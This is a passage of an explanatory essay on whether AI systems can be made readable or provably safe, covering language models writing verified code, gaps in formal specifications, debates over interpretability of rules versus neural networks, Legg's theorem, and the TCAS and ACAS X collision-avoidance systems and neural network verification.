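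The plan assumes that the world can be broken into parts that are each simple once a person understands the others. Ruthenis's main evidence is that people already understand cells, economies and computer programs this way. But Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that people may know some things only by intuition, and recognising one's mother looks like a good example. Ruthenis guessed in September 2025 that the work would take three to five years, but had only preliminary ideas for solving one of the three main problems, which is how to sort raw data into sets a computer could learn from.

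### How well language models write verified code

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought writing the code and proving it correct were the hardest parts of their plan. Language models have since become much better at both, but their success depends on how much of the work someone has already done.

The easiest task is supplying missing hints for a proof about an existing program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports how leading models did on a set of such problems. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), models had to prove theorems about existing software. Li, Yang and colleagues gave models only a specification and asked for both the program and the proof. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a system that starts from a plain-language request, so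 it must write the specification too.

| The model starts with | It has to write | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program with an incomplete proof | The missing hints | About 89% for the best model | *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* |
| Existing software and a theorem about it | The proof | 100%, or 89% under stricter rules (Claude Opus 5) | *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* |
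| A specification for a textbook-style task | Program and proof | 77.2% | Li, Yang and colleagues |
| A specification for a classical algorithm | Program and proof | 48.1% | Li, Yang and colleagues |
| Specifications for parts of a real software library | Programs and proofs | 22.2% | Li, Yang and colleagues |
| A request in plain language | Specification, program and proof | 44.5% to 80.0% on three sets of tasks | *From Natural Language to Verified C* |

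These rates are only roughly comparable because they come from different models and tasks. The library tasks were hard partly because several functions had to work together, as when one function saves a setting that another has to find later. Li, Yang and colleagues allowed $30 and three hours per task, and the hardest library tasks often came close to the time limit, so a larger budget might have helped. Claude Opus 5's 100 proofs cost $135 in total. Eleven failed the stricter rules, which forbid certain unproved assumptions, so a user has to check what a proof assumes as well as whether it passes. Weaker models do much worse. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six models with publicly available weights one attempt at each of 100 theorems, and the best of them proved 12.

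People working closely with AI have achieved much more. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to help verify xv6, a small operating system kernel. The kernel, the core that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, has 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. A proof checker verified it, so nobody had to read it. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail and helped design its intermediate parts, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper.

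*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct, estimates that this level of assurance has become 20 to 40 times cheaper. All of this is good evidence that AI can supply proofs for conventional software. It is much weaker evidence that AI can turn a network's own knowledge into code, since programmers already knew how to write kernels and software libraries.

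### What a correct proof can miss

Like the "largest yellow cluster" rule, a wrong program can satisfy an incomplete specification. If the specification for finding the largest number in a list didn't require the output to be in the list, a program could ignore minus signs, add up the numbers and return 15 for the list 3, 7, 5, and there would still be a valid proof that it met the specification.

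Gaps in specifications are less obvious in real examples. The system in *AxDafny* (2026) wrote verified programs for 75 of 100 easy competition problems, but only 32 passed the competition's own tests. Another 39 were too slow, and four used too much memory. No program failed for giving a wrong answer, so the proofs had worked as intended, but the specifications did not limit time or memory. Translating the programs into Python for testing may also have slowed them down. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports a more worrying case, in which a program derived its encryption keys with parts in the wrong order and still passed every proof.

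Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can respond only with those words or with one of a few listed errors. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran the system to confirm that it does respond. The theorem also does not cover whether one program can spy on another's data.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to stay in charge of specifications, and recent results support them. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested AI agents on 500 real software problems. Agents that had to write their own specification did no better than agents working without one, and only 56% of the specifications passed an audit. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person directed a group of AI models that made 2,087 additions to a project in 37 days. No incorrect proof entered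 the project's records. The errors were in the design and in the statements to be proved, so the person focused on those.

The model of the machine can also be wrong, even when the specification is right. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on an existing formal description of the processor and found a bug in it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) treats missing requirements and inaccurate models as separate gaps, and argues that people generally can't be certain they have closed either in a changing world.

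### Whether "does no harm" can be a specification

Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest examples require a formal definition of harm. In their plan, AI that designs DNA would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs like this are not realistic in the near future. A DNA sequence can do harm in many ways, such as by serving as the genome of a virus or being inserted into a human cell. To predict precisely what a new virus would do, scientists would have to simulate an entire human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and the body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

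For other harms, people don't even agree on a definition. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, and asks whether it should count as misinformation. "Does no harm" has no agreed formal statement, so there is no definite property to prove.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, divides the problem into a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks an AI system against both. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate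 software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

Still, a fifth of the risk is worth removing. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A commenter on Dickson's essay makes a similar point about DNA, suggesting machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Biologists could list those pathogens, although the proof would not cover a new one missing from the list. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that securing only what people can formally define would still greatly reduce the ways AI agents could exploit a system.

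Some critics accept part of this. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified tools, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to both critics, one reader called it "risible" to expect people to be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another thought most of the programme was unrealistic but that software security was worth pursuing.

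The xv6 proof supports the second reader's view. It covers a sandbox, a restricted area where users can run unverified programs. A program in the sandbox cannot corrupt the kernel or change any files except those already open to it when it starts. This is a non-trivial safety property, and it would apply equally to a program written by a hostile AI. But the program can still print anything on the screen, and the proof does not protect the person reading it.

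## The case that explicit form does not make a complex system readable

A proof can replace reading the program only for properties that someone has managed to specify. People have to check everything else by reading, and a third group of researchers doubts that people can read a large program well enough to do so. These sceptics think any system that contains a lot of knowledge is hard to read, whether the knowledge is stored as rules or as the numbers in a neural network. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

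### Taking the labels away

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, uses a causal diagram of the kind found in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how much it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth then replaces the labels with random strings. These are the diagram's arrows before and after, with strings made up for this illustration:

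```
season    -> sprinkler        k3v -> q8t
season    -> rain             k3v -> m2x
sprinkler -> wet              q8t -> w9d
rain      -> wet              m2x -> w9d
wet       -> slippery         w9d -> h4b
```

The variable names don't affect the model's arithmetic. Wentworth points out that the same code could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If there are four seasons and every other variable is either true or false, the model consists of the same five arrows and 17 probabilities under either set of names.

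Wentworth agrees that the model isn't meant to connect its labels to real rain, but thinks this connection is what interpretability is about. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they count it as a success because they have learned what the neuron stands for. The equivalent for a diagram would be to cover the labels and work out which node stands for rain, and Wentworth sees no reason to expect that to be easier. The labels can even do harm, because people who read "rain" on a node may think they already know what it represents, while people looking at an unlabelled network know they still have to find out.

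This warning applies to programs that a neural network writes, since the network also picks the variable names. It applies to ordinary data too, such as the heart-rate column in the pneumonia records, which mostly contained zeros that were not heart rates. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth added that variables in large human-written programs come to mean something other than their names suggest, and that this causes many common bugs.

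Several readers replied that labels often have a solid basis. The season can come from a calendar, and the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve. This reply works for facts that someone measures and feeds into a model, such as a patient's age, but not for the many quantities that a large system learns to compute between the input and the answer.

### What is left without the names

In comments collected in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, xuan, a doctoral student at MIT who worked on probabilistic programming, distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. Naming interpretability means knowing what each part of a model stands for. Structural interpretability means being able to see how the parts fit together and what each one does. Replacing the names with random strings removes only the first kind, so a reader of the right-hand column above can still see that k3v affects w9d only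 through q8t and m2x.

Code keeps even more of its structure. This is the function from the plus-shape puzzle with every name replaced by a letter:

```python
def f(a):
    b = [c[:] for c in a]
    for d in range(1, len(a) - 1):
        for e in range(1, len(a[0]) - 1):
            g = [(d, e), (d-1, e), (d+1, e), (d, e-1), (d, e+1)]
            if all(a[h][i] == 4 for h, i in g):
                for h, i in g:
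                    b[h][i] = 8
    return b
```

A programmer can still work out that the program looks for a cell and four neighbours that all contain 4, and changes them to 8. They no longer know that 4 means yellow, but they can work out what happens to a solid three-by-three square. A neural network's stored numbers contain no comparable list of steps. Another reader of Wentworth's post made the same point about causal diagrams. Finding that a network was doing standard probability calculations on a huge diagram would be a big advance, the reader argued, even if researchers couldn't understand the diagram. With an explicit diagram, researchers know from the start that the system is doing those calculations.

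According to xuan, most programs that current systems learn have a readable structure because researchers design their vocabulary. One such system writes programs that describe how a measurement changes over time, and a reader can tell from them whether it has a steady trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden break. Researchers might be able to recover names too, since they have begun to use language models to make scrambled code readable. xuan accepts that this approach may be less capable in areas such as low-level vision.

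In reply to xuan, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that small models, such as one that generates handwritten characters, can be readable. But Byrnes doubts that this would still be true of a program that models the whole world, including the colour of tyres, rules of etiquette and which trick to try on a maths problem, because it might be a billion times more complicated. It is also unclear how anyone could automatically put English labels on the hunches of a great physicist.

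xuan answered with three large symbolic models that people already use. Unity is a game engine that simulates physical objects, RenderMan is the program Pixar uses to calculate how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates epidemics. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand, but xuan considers them far more interpretable than learned neural models. They are good evidence that explicit models can grow well past what fits in one head and remain workable. However, people designed them, and could divide them into parts that made sense to the people working on them. They also cover subjects such as optics, where scientists had written down much of the theory beforehand. xuan admits that the difficult part is getting a machine to write models like these.

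### Long rule lists and small networks

Small rules also look clear because they are short. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent:

- A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Each part makes sense by itself, such as a branch in a decision tree for patients whose blood pressure is over 150.
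- Researchers understand the training method, and can prove, for example, that it always settles on a single solution.

If a rule list is large enough, no one can work through it in a reasonable time. People may disagree about what counts as reasonable, but human abilities are limited enough that this makes little difference for a very large model. Lipton therefore argues that no type of model is readable merely because of its form, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

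A model can also be very large even when each answer takes only a few steps. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have about a million endpoints. A doctor could easily check the 20 answers that led to one patient's result, but would still have little idea how the tree treats other patients.

Simple models can fail the second test too, because they often need heavily processed inputs to compete with neural networks, and those inputs may have no intuitive meaning. Lipton and colleagues found that linear models using hospital records could approach a neural network's accuracy only with such inputs. A network that works on the raw records at least starts from facts that a doctor recognises.

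Lipton's argument is about what is possible. He did not measure how well people read either type of model, though other researchers have since. The pneumonia study is a useful check on his argument because its larger rule sets were not much smaller than the network. The team could still read one rule, such as the one about asthma, without the rest, while a single weight in the network meant nothing without the others. Explicit form therefore helped at a similar size, but only with one part at a time, and nobody claimed to have understood all the rules together.

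### A complicated subject needs a complicated model

Critics of neural networks often describe them as "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning huge tables of numbers that nobody can understand. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) thinks the matrices are not what makes networks hard to understand. Researchers have fully worked out how some small networks compute their answers. They have also found individual neurons in larger networks that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. All of these networks consist of matrices. The networks that remain mysterious learned from something enormous, such as all the text people have written.

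1a3orn then asks whether any other kind of model could predict human text as well as GPT-4 and be simpler. People write about everything, real or imagined, so a model that predicts their text well has to represent most of what they know. 1a3orn is highly confident that any such model would at first be very hard to interpret, whatever its form.

The program that MIPS extracted for binary addition is easy to read, but this fits the argument because binary addition is so simple. The argument's main prediction is that any rule-based system that comes close to GPT-4 at predicting text will be hard to read. Nobody could test this, because no rule-based system had come that close.

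The prediction is only about initial difficulty. 1a3orn compares today's researchers to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs at Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, from which Kepler soon worked out his laws. The comparison is encouraging but could mislead, because those tables had a few short rules behind them, and nobody knows whether the same is true of everything people write.

In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by asking where an AI system would store the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers write such facts into the source code, they must also cover tyres that aren't black and black tyres that are muddy, and the code would become too long for anyone to understand. If they leave such facts out, the code must include a way to learn them. That learning method can be short and clear, but a short, clear method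 also produced GPT-3, an earlier language model that everyone in this debate calls inscrutable.

Some people who replied to Byrnes thought there could be a third option, a better learning method that stores what it learns as separate concepts in a known format. People could then look up any one concept, even if there were a billion. Ruthenis hopes to build something close to this, but nobody has yet done it for general knowledge of the world.

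### Legg's theorem

Some sceptics also appeal to a mathematical result. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor p learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proved that

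if p learns every sequence ω with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. He also proved that predictors only slightly longer than n can do the job. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex, even if it has unlimited time, memory and data.

The proof takes any predictor and builds a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence starts with 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, and the second digit is 0. Continuing this way gives 101010…, a simple pattern that this predictor gets wrong at every digit.

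A program can produce the contrary sequence ω by running p and flipping each answer. This program is longer than p by only a constant amount, so K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c. Since p fails on ω, if p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then K(ω) must be greater than n. Therefore K(p) + c is also greater than n.

The theorem applies to predictors that must learn to predict every sequence up to some complexity, so it sets no minimum length for a rule that handles one task, such as a program that solves a single ARC puzzle. Legg shows that a predictor that always guesses 0 can learn some extremely complex sequences, those that start with a long random string and then continue with zeros forever.

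Legg also shows that the difficult sequences are practically impossible to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n digits can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. It tries all short programs and picks one that matches the digits so far. After a hundred digits, it could need about 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess, which would make it useless in practice. Legg notes that a similar theorem holds if the measure of complexity includes running time. A very powerful predictor could therefore be short only if it were also extremely slow.

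Complexity in this sense is also different from being hard to read. A telephone directory is complex, because no short program could print it, but anyone can look up a number in it. And some very short programs are hard to understand:

```python
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
```

Anyone can follow each step of some short programs without being able to tell where the steps lead. One such program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops for every positive whole number, which mathematicians still could not prove in August 2025. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, describes a similar case. Researchers wanted to know the longest time that any program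 of a certain tiny size can run before stopping. They did not expect an answer soon, because they would first have to understand one program of that size, called Antihydra.

Legg also showed that once n is large enough, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even if it does. For reasonable choices of mathematical system, he puts the threshold at about 1,000 binary digits, which is roughly the information in two lines of text. This doesn't rule out proving other things about the same predictor, such as that it can't change a file.

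### From a short program to noise

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) uses Legg's theorem to question the hope that a short, beautiful algorithm for intelligence would be safe. Wyeth thinks such an algorithm probably exists. But the code that trains a language model is already fairly simple, while the trained model is very complicated, and the theorem suggests that any powerful learner will become complicated too. A short algorithm would learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise", so it is unclear how starting out simple would make it safer.

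Wyeth fairly calls the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". Language models don't have to learn every sequence up to some complexity, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The word "noise" comes from the theory of compression. A file that is as short as possible has no patterns left that could shorten it further, so it looks random. Ruthenis, by contrast, expects that compressing knowledge far enough will make it well organised. Readable code is never as short as possible, because programmers deliberately add length with descriptive names and familiar layouts. Ruthenis's plan might therefore need to stop short of full compression.

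Some benefits raised in replies to Wyeth don't depend on readability. One reader thought a well-understood design could rule out particular kinds of failure, though safety requires ruling out all of them. The same reader warned that understanding a system often just means knowing how it will kill you. Wyeth also thinks a deeper theory of intelligence could lead to safer systems, because people could choose the systems' goals more wisely.

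### Restricting how a system is built

A commenter on Byrnes's post gave a different reason to prefer explicit programs. The commenter argued that in any field, people make complex things secure by restricting how they build them, rather than by trying to secure them afterwards. Proving that software is secure can be quite easy if programmers write it in a suitable formal language from the start. It is very hard to prove even basic facts about an unknown program from the internet, and it would be harder still for GPT-3, with its 175 billion stored numbers.

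The Collatz loop is hard to analyse because a `while` loop can run for any length of time. The puzzle function uses only `for` loops over the cells of a finite grid, so people can be sure it stops without knowing what it is for. If every operation in a DSL finishes and the language has no open-ended loops, every program in it finishes, including programs too long for anyone to read. Restricting the input can also help. Another commenter pointed out that computers have confirmed the Collatz conjecture for all numbers up to 2⁷¹, so the loop is known to stop for any starting number that fits in 64 bits.

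This reply accepts much of what the sceptics say, since it relies on guarantees from the method used to build a system and doesn't assume that anyone can read the result. However, a method guarantees only certain properties. Languages in which every program stops are easy to design, but nobody has designed one in which every program is harmless. The commenter believed that methods for reliably producing benign AI probably exist, but did not describe one.

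### How large is too large

A later review comment on Wentworth's post agreed with its main point but thought the title went too far. If one method needs 5 unlabelled numbers to solve a problem and another needs 5,000, the smaller model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but nobody can interpret either. The reviewer suggested a more modest title saying that systems based on logic and probability can be giant inscrutable messes too.

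Byrnes and xuan differ mainly over which of these cases matters. xuan compares two ways of building a model and prefers the more readable one. Byrnes agrees that it would be more readable, but expects that by the time AI matches people at most intellectual work, both kinds will be far too large to understand. The writer Gwern had gone further, saying that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Byrnes called that an exaggeration, since even a model of handwritten characters is useful, and claimed only that such models are too simple for AGI.

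Both sides therefore accept that people can read small rules if the labels are accurate. The puzzle function and the short list for predicting arrests are examples, while the hospital readmission model, with its thousands of terms, is a borderline case. The sceptics' argument barely weakens the case for a program that solves one puzzle or sorts defendants by age and past offences, but it is a serious objection to the hope of writing down all the information stored in a large language model and then reading it.

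## The case for accurate prediction without a readable rule

If large systems are unreadable whatever form they take, people may be safer with the system that makes the fewest mistakes. Supporters of this view treat accuracy as a safety property in its own right, because a wrong answer can injure someone even if people can read the rule behind it. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have a dangerous disease. A readable model that detects 85% of cases misses 150, while an opaque model that detects 90% misses 100. If both raise the same number of false alarms, anyone who prefers the readable model has to show that being able to read it makes up for the 50 extra missed cases.

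### Medicine often works without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his conclusion that, without firm evidence of other benefits to patients, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". London points out that doctors trust aspirin and lithium because patients get better. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century but still aren't sure why it helps.

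Some treatments with convincing explanations have turned out to be harmful. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Researchers also gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting it to protect them, and stopped the trial early because the people taking it got more lung cancer and died at a higher rate. A readable rule can mislead in the same way if people accept it because it sounds right.

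On this view, the asthma rule in the pneumonia study was correct about patients who got the usual hospital care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. The remedy is to test a model on the decision it will inform, preferably in a trial that compares patients' outcomes with those under ordinary care. But an accuracy test on more records from the same hospitals would have missed the problem, because those patients had also received the usual care. The team found the problem by reading the rule, before anyone was at risk. A trial might have caught it too, though possibly only after some asthmatics had gone home without treatment.

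Hatherley and colleagues accept that medicine's unexplained successes are a strong objection to banning opaque systems altogether. But they argue that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if a doctor uses it well. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, as happened with the program for diagnosing abdominal pain that Michie and Johnston described. In one study, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image. One said it didn't have to be very accurate, since the pathologist would examine those areas anyway. A less accurate but more readable system might therefore leave patients better off. That possibility is a reason to measure patients' outcomes, which could just as easily favour the opaque system.

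*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. In the pathologists' example, the system does not act on its own, because a person makes the final judgement.

### Skill that people cannot write down

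Requiring a system to state its reasons can also make it less skilful. The program AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, used a tree search to explore how the game might continue and a neural network to judge how promising each position was. People can follow the search because it is a series of board positions. The network's judgement matters more, but it depends on a huge number of earlier games, and nobody can trace it to particular ones.

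Programmers could easily add explanations by picking out a few possible continuations that agree with the network's judgement. These might convince a spectator, but they would reveal little about where the judgement came from. Programmers could also use more of the computing time for search and less for the network. People could then follow more of each decision, but the program would play worse, as would a human master who played only moves they could justify in words.

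A track record can sometimes take the place of reasons. An experienced doctor may be unable to explain a hunch, but can still say how many similar patients they have seen and how often such hunches were right. Track records work well in Go because every game has a clear result. They are much less useful if nobody finds out whether earlier answers were right, or if the new case is unlike the old ones.

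### Hand-written rules for avoiding collisions

Aviation provides more direct evidence, because engineers have built both a set of hand-written rules and a computed table for the same job. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft. If a collision seems likely, TCAS II, the version on these airliners, also gives an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, outline how its rules choose an instruction:

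1. Extend both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other, the pilot needs an instruction.
2. Project a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. Choose the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft.
3. Project several instructions in that direction, and choose the mildest one that leaves enough distance, for example 400 feet.

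These steps are easy to understand, but the full logic has many more rules, for example to handle inaccurate sensors or several aircraft at once. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) notes that people had built the logic by hand over many years and that it contained rules "whose justification has been lost". Engineers could read these rules without knowing what they were for. Katz and colleagues add that even a small change can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

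In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany. The collision avoidance system TCAS instructed one pilot to climb, but an air traffic controller told the same pilot to descend, and the pilot obeyed the controller. The other pilot followed TCAS and also descended. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS could have prevented the collision by telling the second pilot to climb instead, but its rules did not allow this. Engineers later changed the rules to handle that situation.

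Needless alerts are a more common problem. In some situations, over 80% of TCAS alerts occurred during normal procedures with no risk of collision. These alerts also affect safety, because pilots who get too many may stop trusting the system.

### A table that a computer works out

The newer system, ACAS X, replaces most of the rules with a table of numbers. Engineers first describe the problem to a computer. They divide the possible situations, or states, into up to 10 million combinations of facts such as the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds and the time left before they could collide. They estimate how likely each state is to lead to each of the others, given that pilots may react slowly or unexpectedly. They also set penalties, including a very large one for a near collision and a small one for an alert.

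The computer starts with the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming. For each state s and action a, it calculates

Q(s, a) = c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where c(a) is the cost of the action itself, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′, and V(s′) is the cost of the best action from there. The sum covers every possible next state.

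Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an instruction has a penalty of 10. In one state just before a possible collision, doing nothing leads to a collision half the time, so its expected penalty is 500. Climbing leads to a collision one time in ten, so its expected penalty is 110, which is 10 for the instruction plus 100 for the risk of collision. Climbing is better, so the state gets a penalty of 110.

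In an earlier state, waiting leads to that dangerous state 5% of the time and to safety otherwise. Its expected cost is therefore 0.05 × 110 = 5.5. Any instruction would cost at least 10, so waiting is better.

The real table also favours waiting in some cases, such as when two aircraft are level and at almost the same height. An early instruction may be unnecessary or wrong, so it can be best to see first which aircraft ends up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Plotting parts of the table made the pattern visible.

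In 2012, a desktop computer could compute the whole table, which took up about 300 megabytes, in about ten minutes. During a flight, the system estimates once a second which states the aircraft might be in. It then averages the penalty for each action over those states, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and picks the action with the lowest average.

This table is like Ken Thompson's chess table in that anyone can look up an entry but can't see the reason for it. However, people can read the penalties and probabilities the computer used. They can debate whether a near collision should carry a larger penalty, for instance, without understanding millions of entries.

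### Which system protects aircraft better

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared the systems in simulations based on American air traffic. The risk of a near collision with TCAS was about 9% of the risk with no system, and with ACAS X it was about 5%. They had tuned ACAS X over six rounds using the same sets of encounters, which may have made it look better than it was.

EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, used different encounters to compare TCAS II with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used simulated encounters representing about 30 billion flight hours.

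| ACAS X compared with TCAS | Kochenderfer and colleagues | EUROCONTROL |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 47% lower collision risk | 16% to 24% greater safety benefit if pilots follow instructions; about 47% greater if one pilot does not |
| Alerts | 40% fewer | About 60% fewer instructions to pilots |
| Where it did worse | 38% more alerts on approaches to parallel runways | Slightly less protection between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft have a system |

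European airliners can now use either system, according to EUROCONTROL. The results are good evidence that a computed table can be safer than rules that experts refined for decades, but they don't show that opaque systems are safer in general. ACAS X also allowed for uncertainty about pilots and sensors, and neither study tested readable rules that a computer had optimised for the same conditions.

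The extra alerts near parallel runways show that testing can expose a fault in the training data if the test data come from somewhere else and include the missing situation. The engineers had left approaches to parallel runways out of the model the computer used to make the table. They found the problem by testing the table on other data, including simulated runway approaches and recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters. Someone still has to think of including the missing situation, and future traffic may bring new ones. The European encounters came mostly from traffic in 2015 and 2016, and EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service because future traffic might be different.

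ACAS X also kept some explicit rules, and one now looks like a weakness. Designers wanted to limit needless alerts, so neither TCAS II nor ACAS Xa gives instructions to climb or descend when an aircraft is near the ground. In TCAS II, these instructions stop below 900 feet for a descending aircraft.

In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington. Wagner (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the US National Transportation Safety Board, that TCAS had worked as designed. It warned the crew about nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision, but the airliner was below the altitude limit for instructions. In a simulation, ACAS Xa gave the warning eight seconds earlier. When investigators simulated ACAS Xa with the limit lowered to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than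 90%. This favours readable rules, because investigators could identify the limit as the reason for the missing instruction and propose a specific change.

### Proving things about a neural network

People can also prove properties of a system they can't read. ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for drones, had a large table, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less memory. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a method for proving properties of these prototype networks.

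Each neuron in such a network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it outputs zero. This second step is called a ReLU. A very small network with two neurons might compute

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b

Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. We can't test every x, but each neuron is either on or off. Once we know which are on, we are left with linear equations that computers can solve quickly. Two neurons give four combinations to check, and 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to checking larger networks.

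Reluplex searches for a counterexample, here an x that makes y greater than 1. It begins with the linear equations and, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes, temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies, and considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only when it has to. In the example, splitting the first neuron is enough. If x is positive or zero, then a = x and b must be 0, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y is again at most 1. These two cases cover every x and neither contains a counterexample, so the property holds.

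The ACAS Xu networks are a much harder problem. There are 45 of them, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft and produces a score for each of five possible instructions. With Reluplex, researchers proved several safety properties and found that a network violated another. They didn't need to know what any neuron stood for, but they had to know what the inputs and outputs meant in order to state the properties. Katz and colleagues give an example of a property for another version of the system, in which the network should always advise going up if both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below.

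Such a proof applies only to the network. If the engineers left a type of runway approach out of the original model, a network could copy the table perfectly and still have the same fault.

### How far verification has come

The first proofs about the ACAS Xu neural networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which tools now get 116 seconds for each of 186 problems about the same networks.

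Many of the newer tools work with ranges instead of single values. In the two-neuron example, a and b can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a quick estimate gives 2 as an upper limit for y. This limit is correct but doesn't prove that y never exceeds 1. The tool can then split the range of x at zero. In each half, one neuron is always off, so y is at most 1. Graphics processors can check many of these smaller ranges at once.

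The competition covers a wide range of networks, though the properties are often modest:

| Network | Stored numbers | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 each | Ten properties of the instructions it gives |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 each | Variations on a sentence get the same label |
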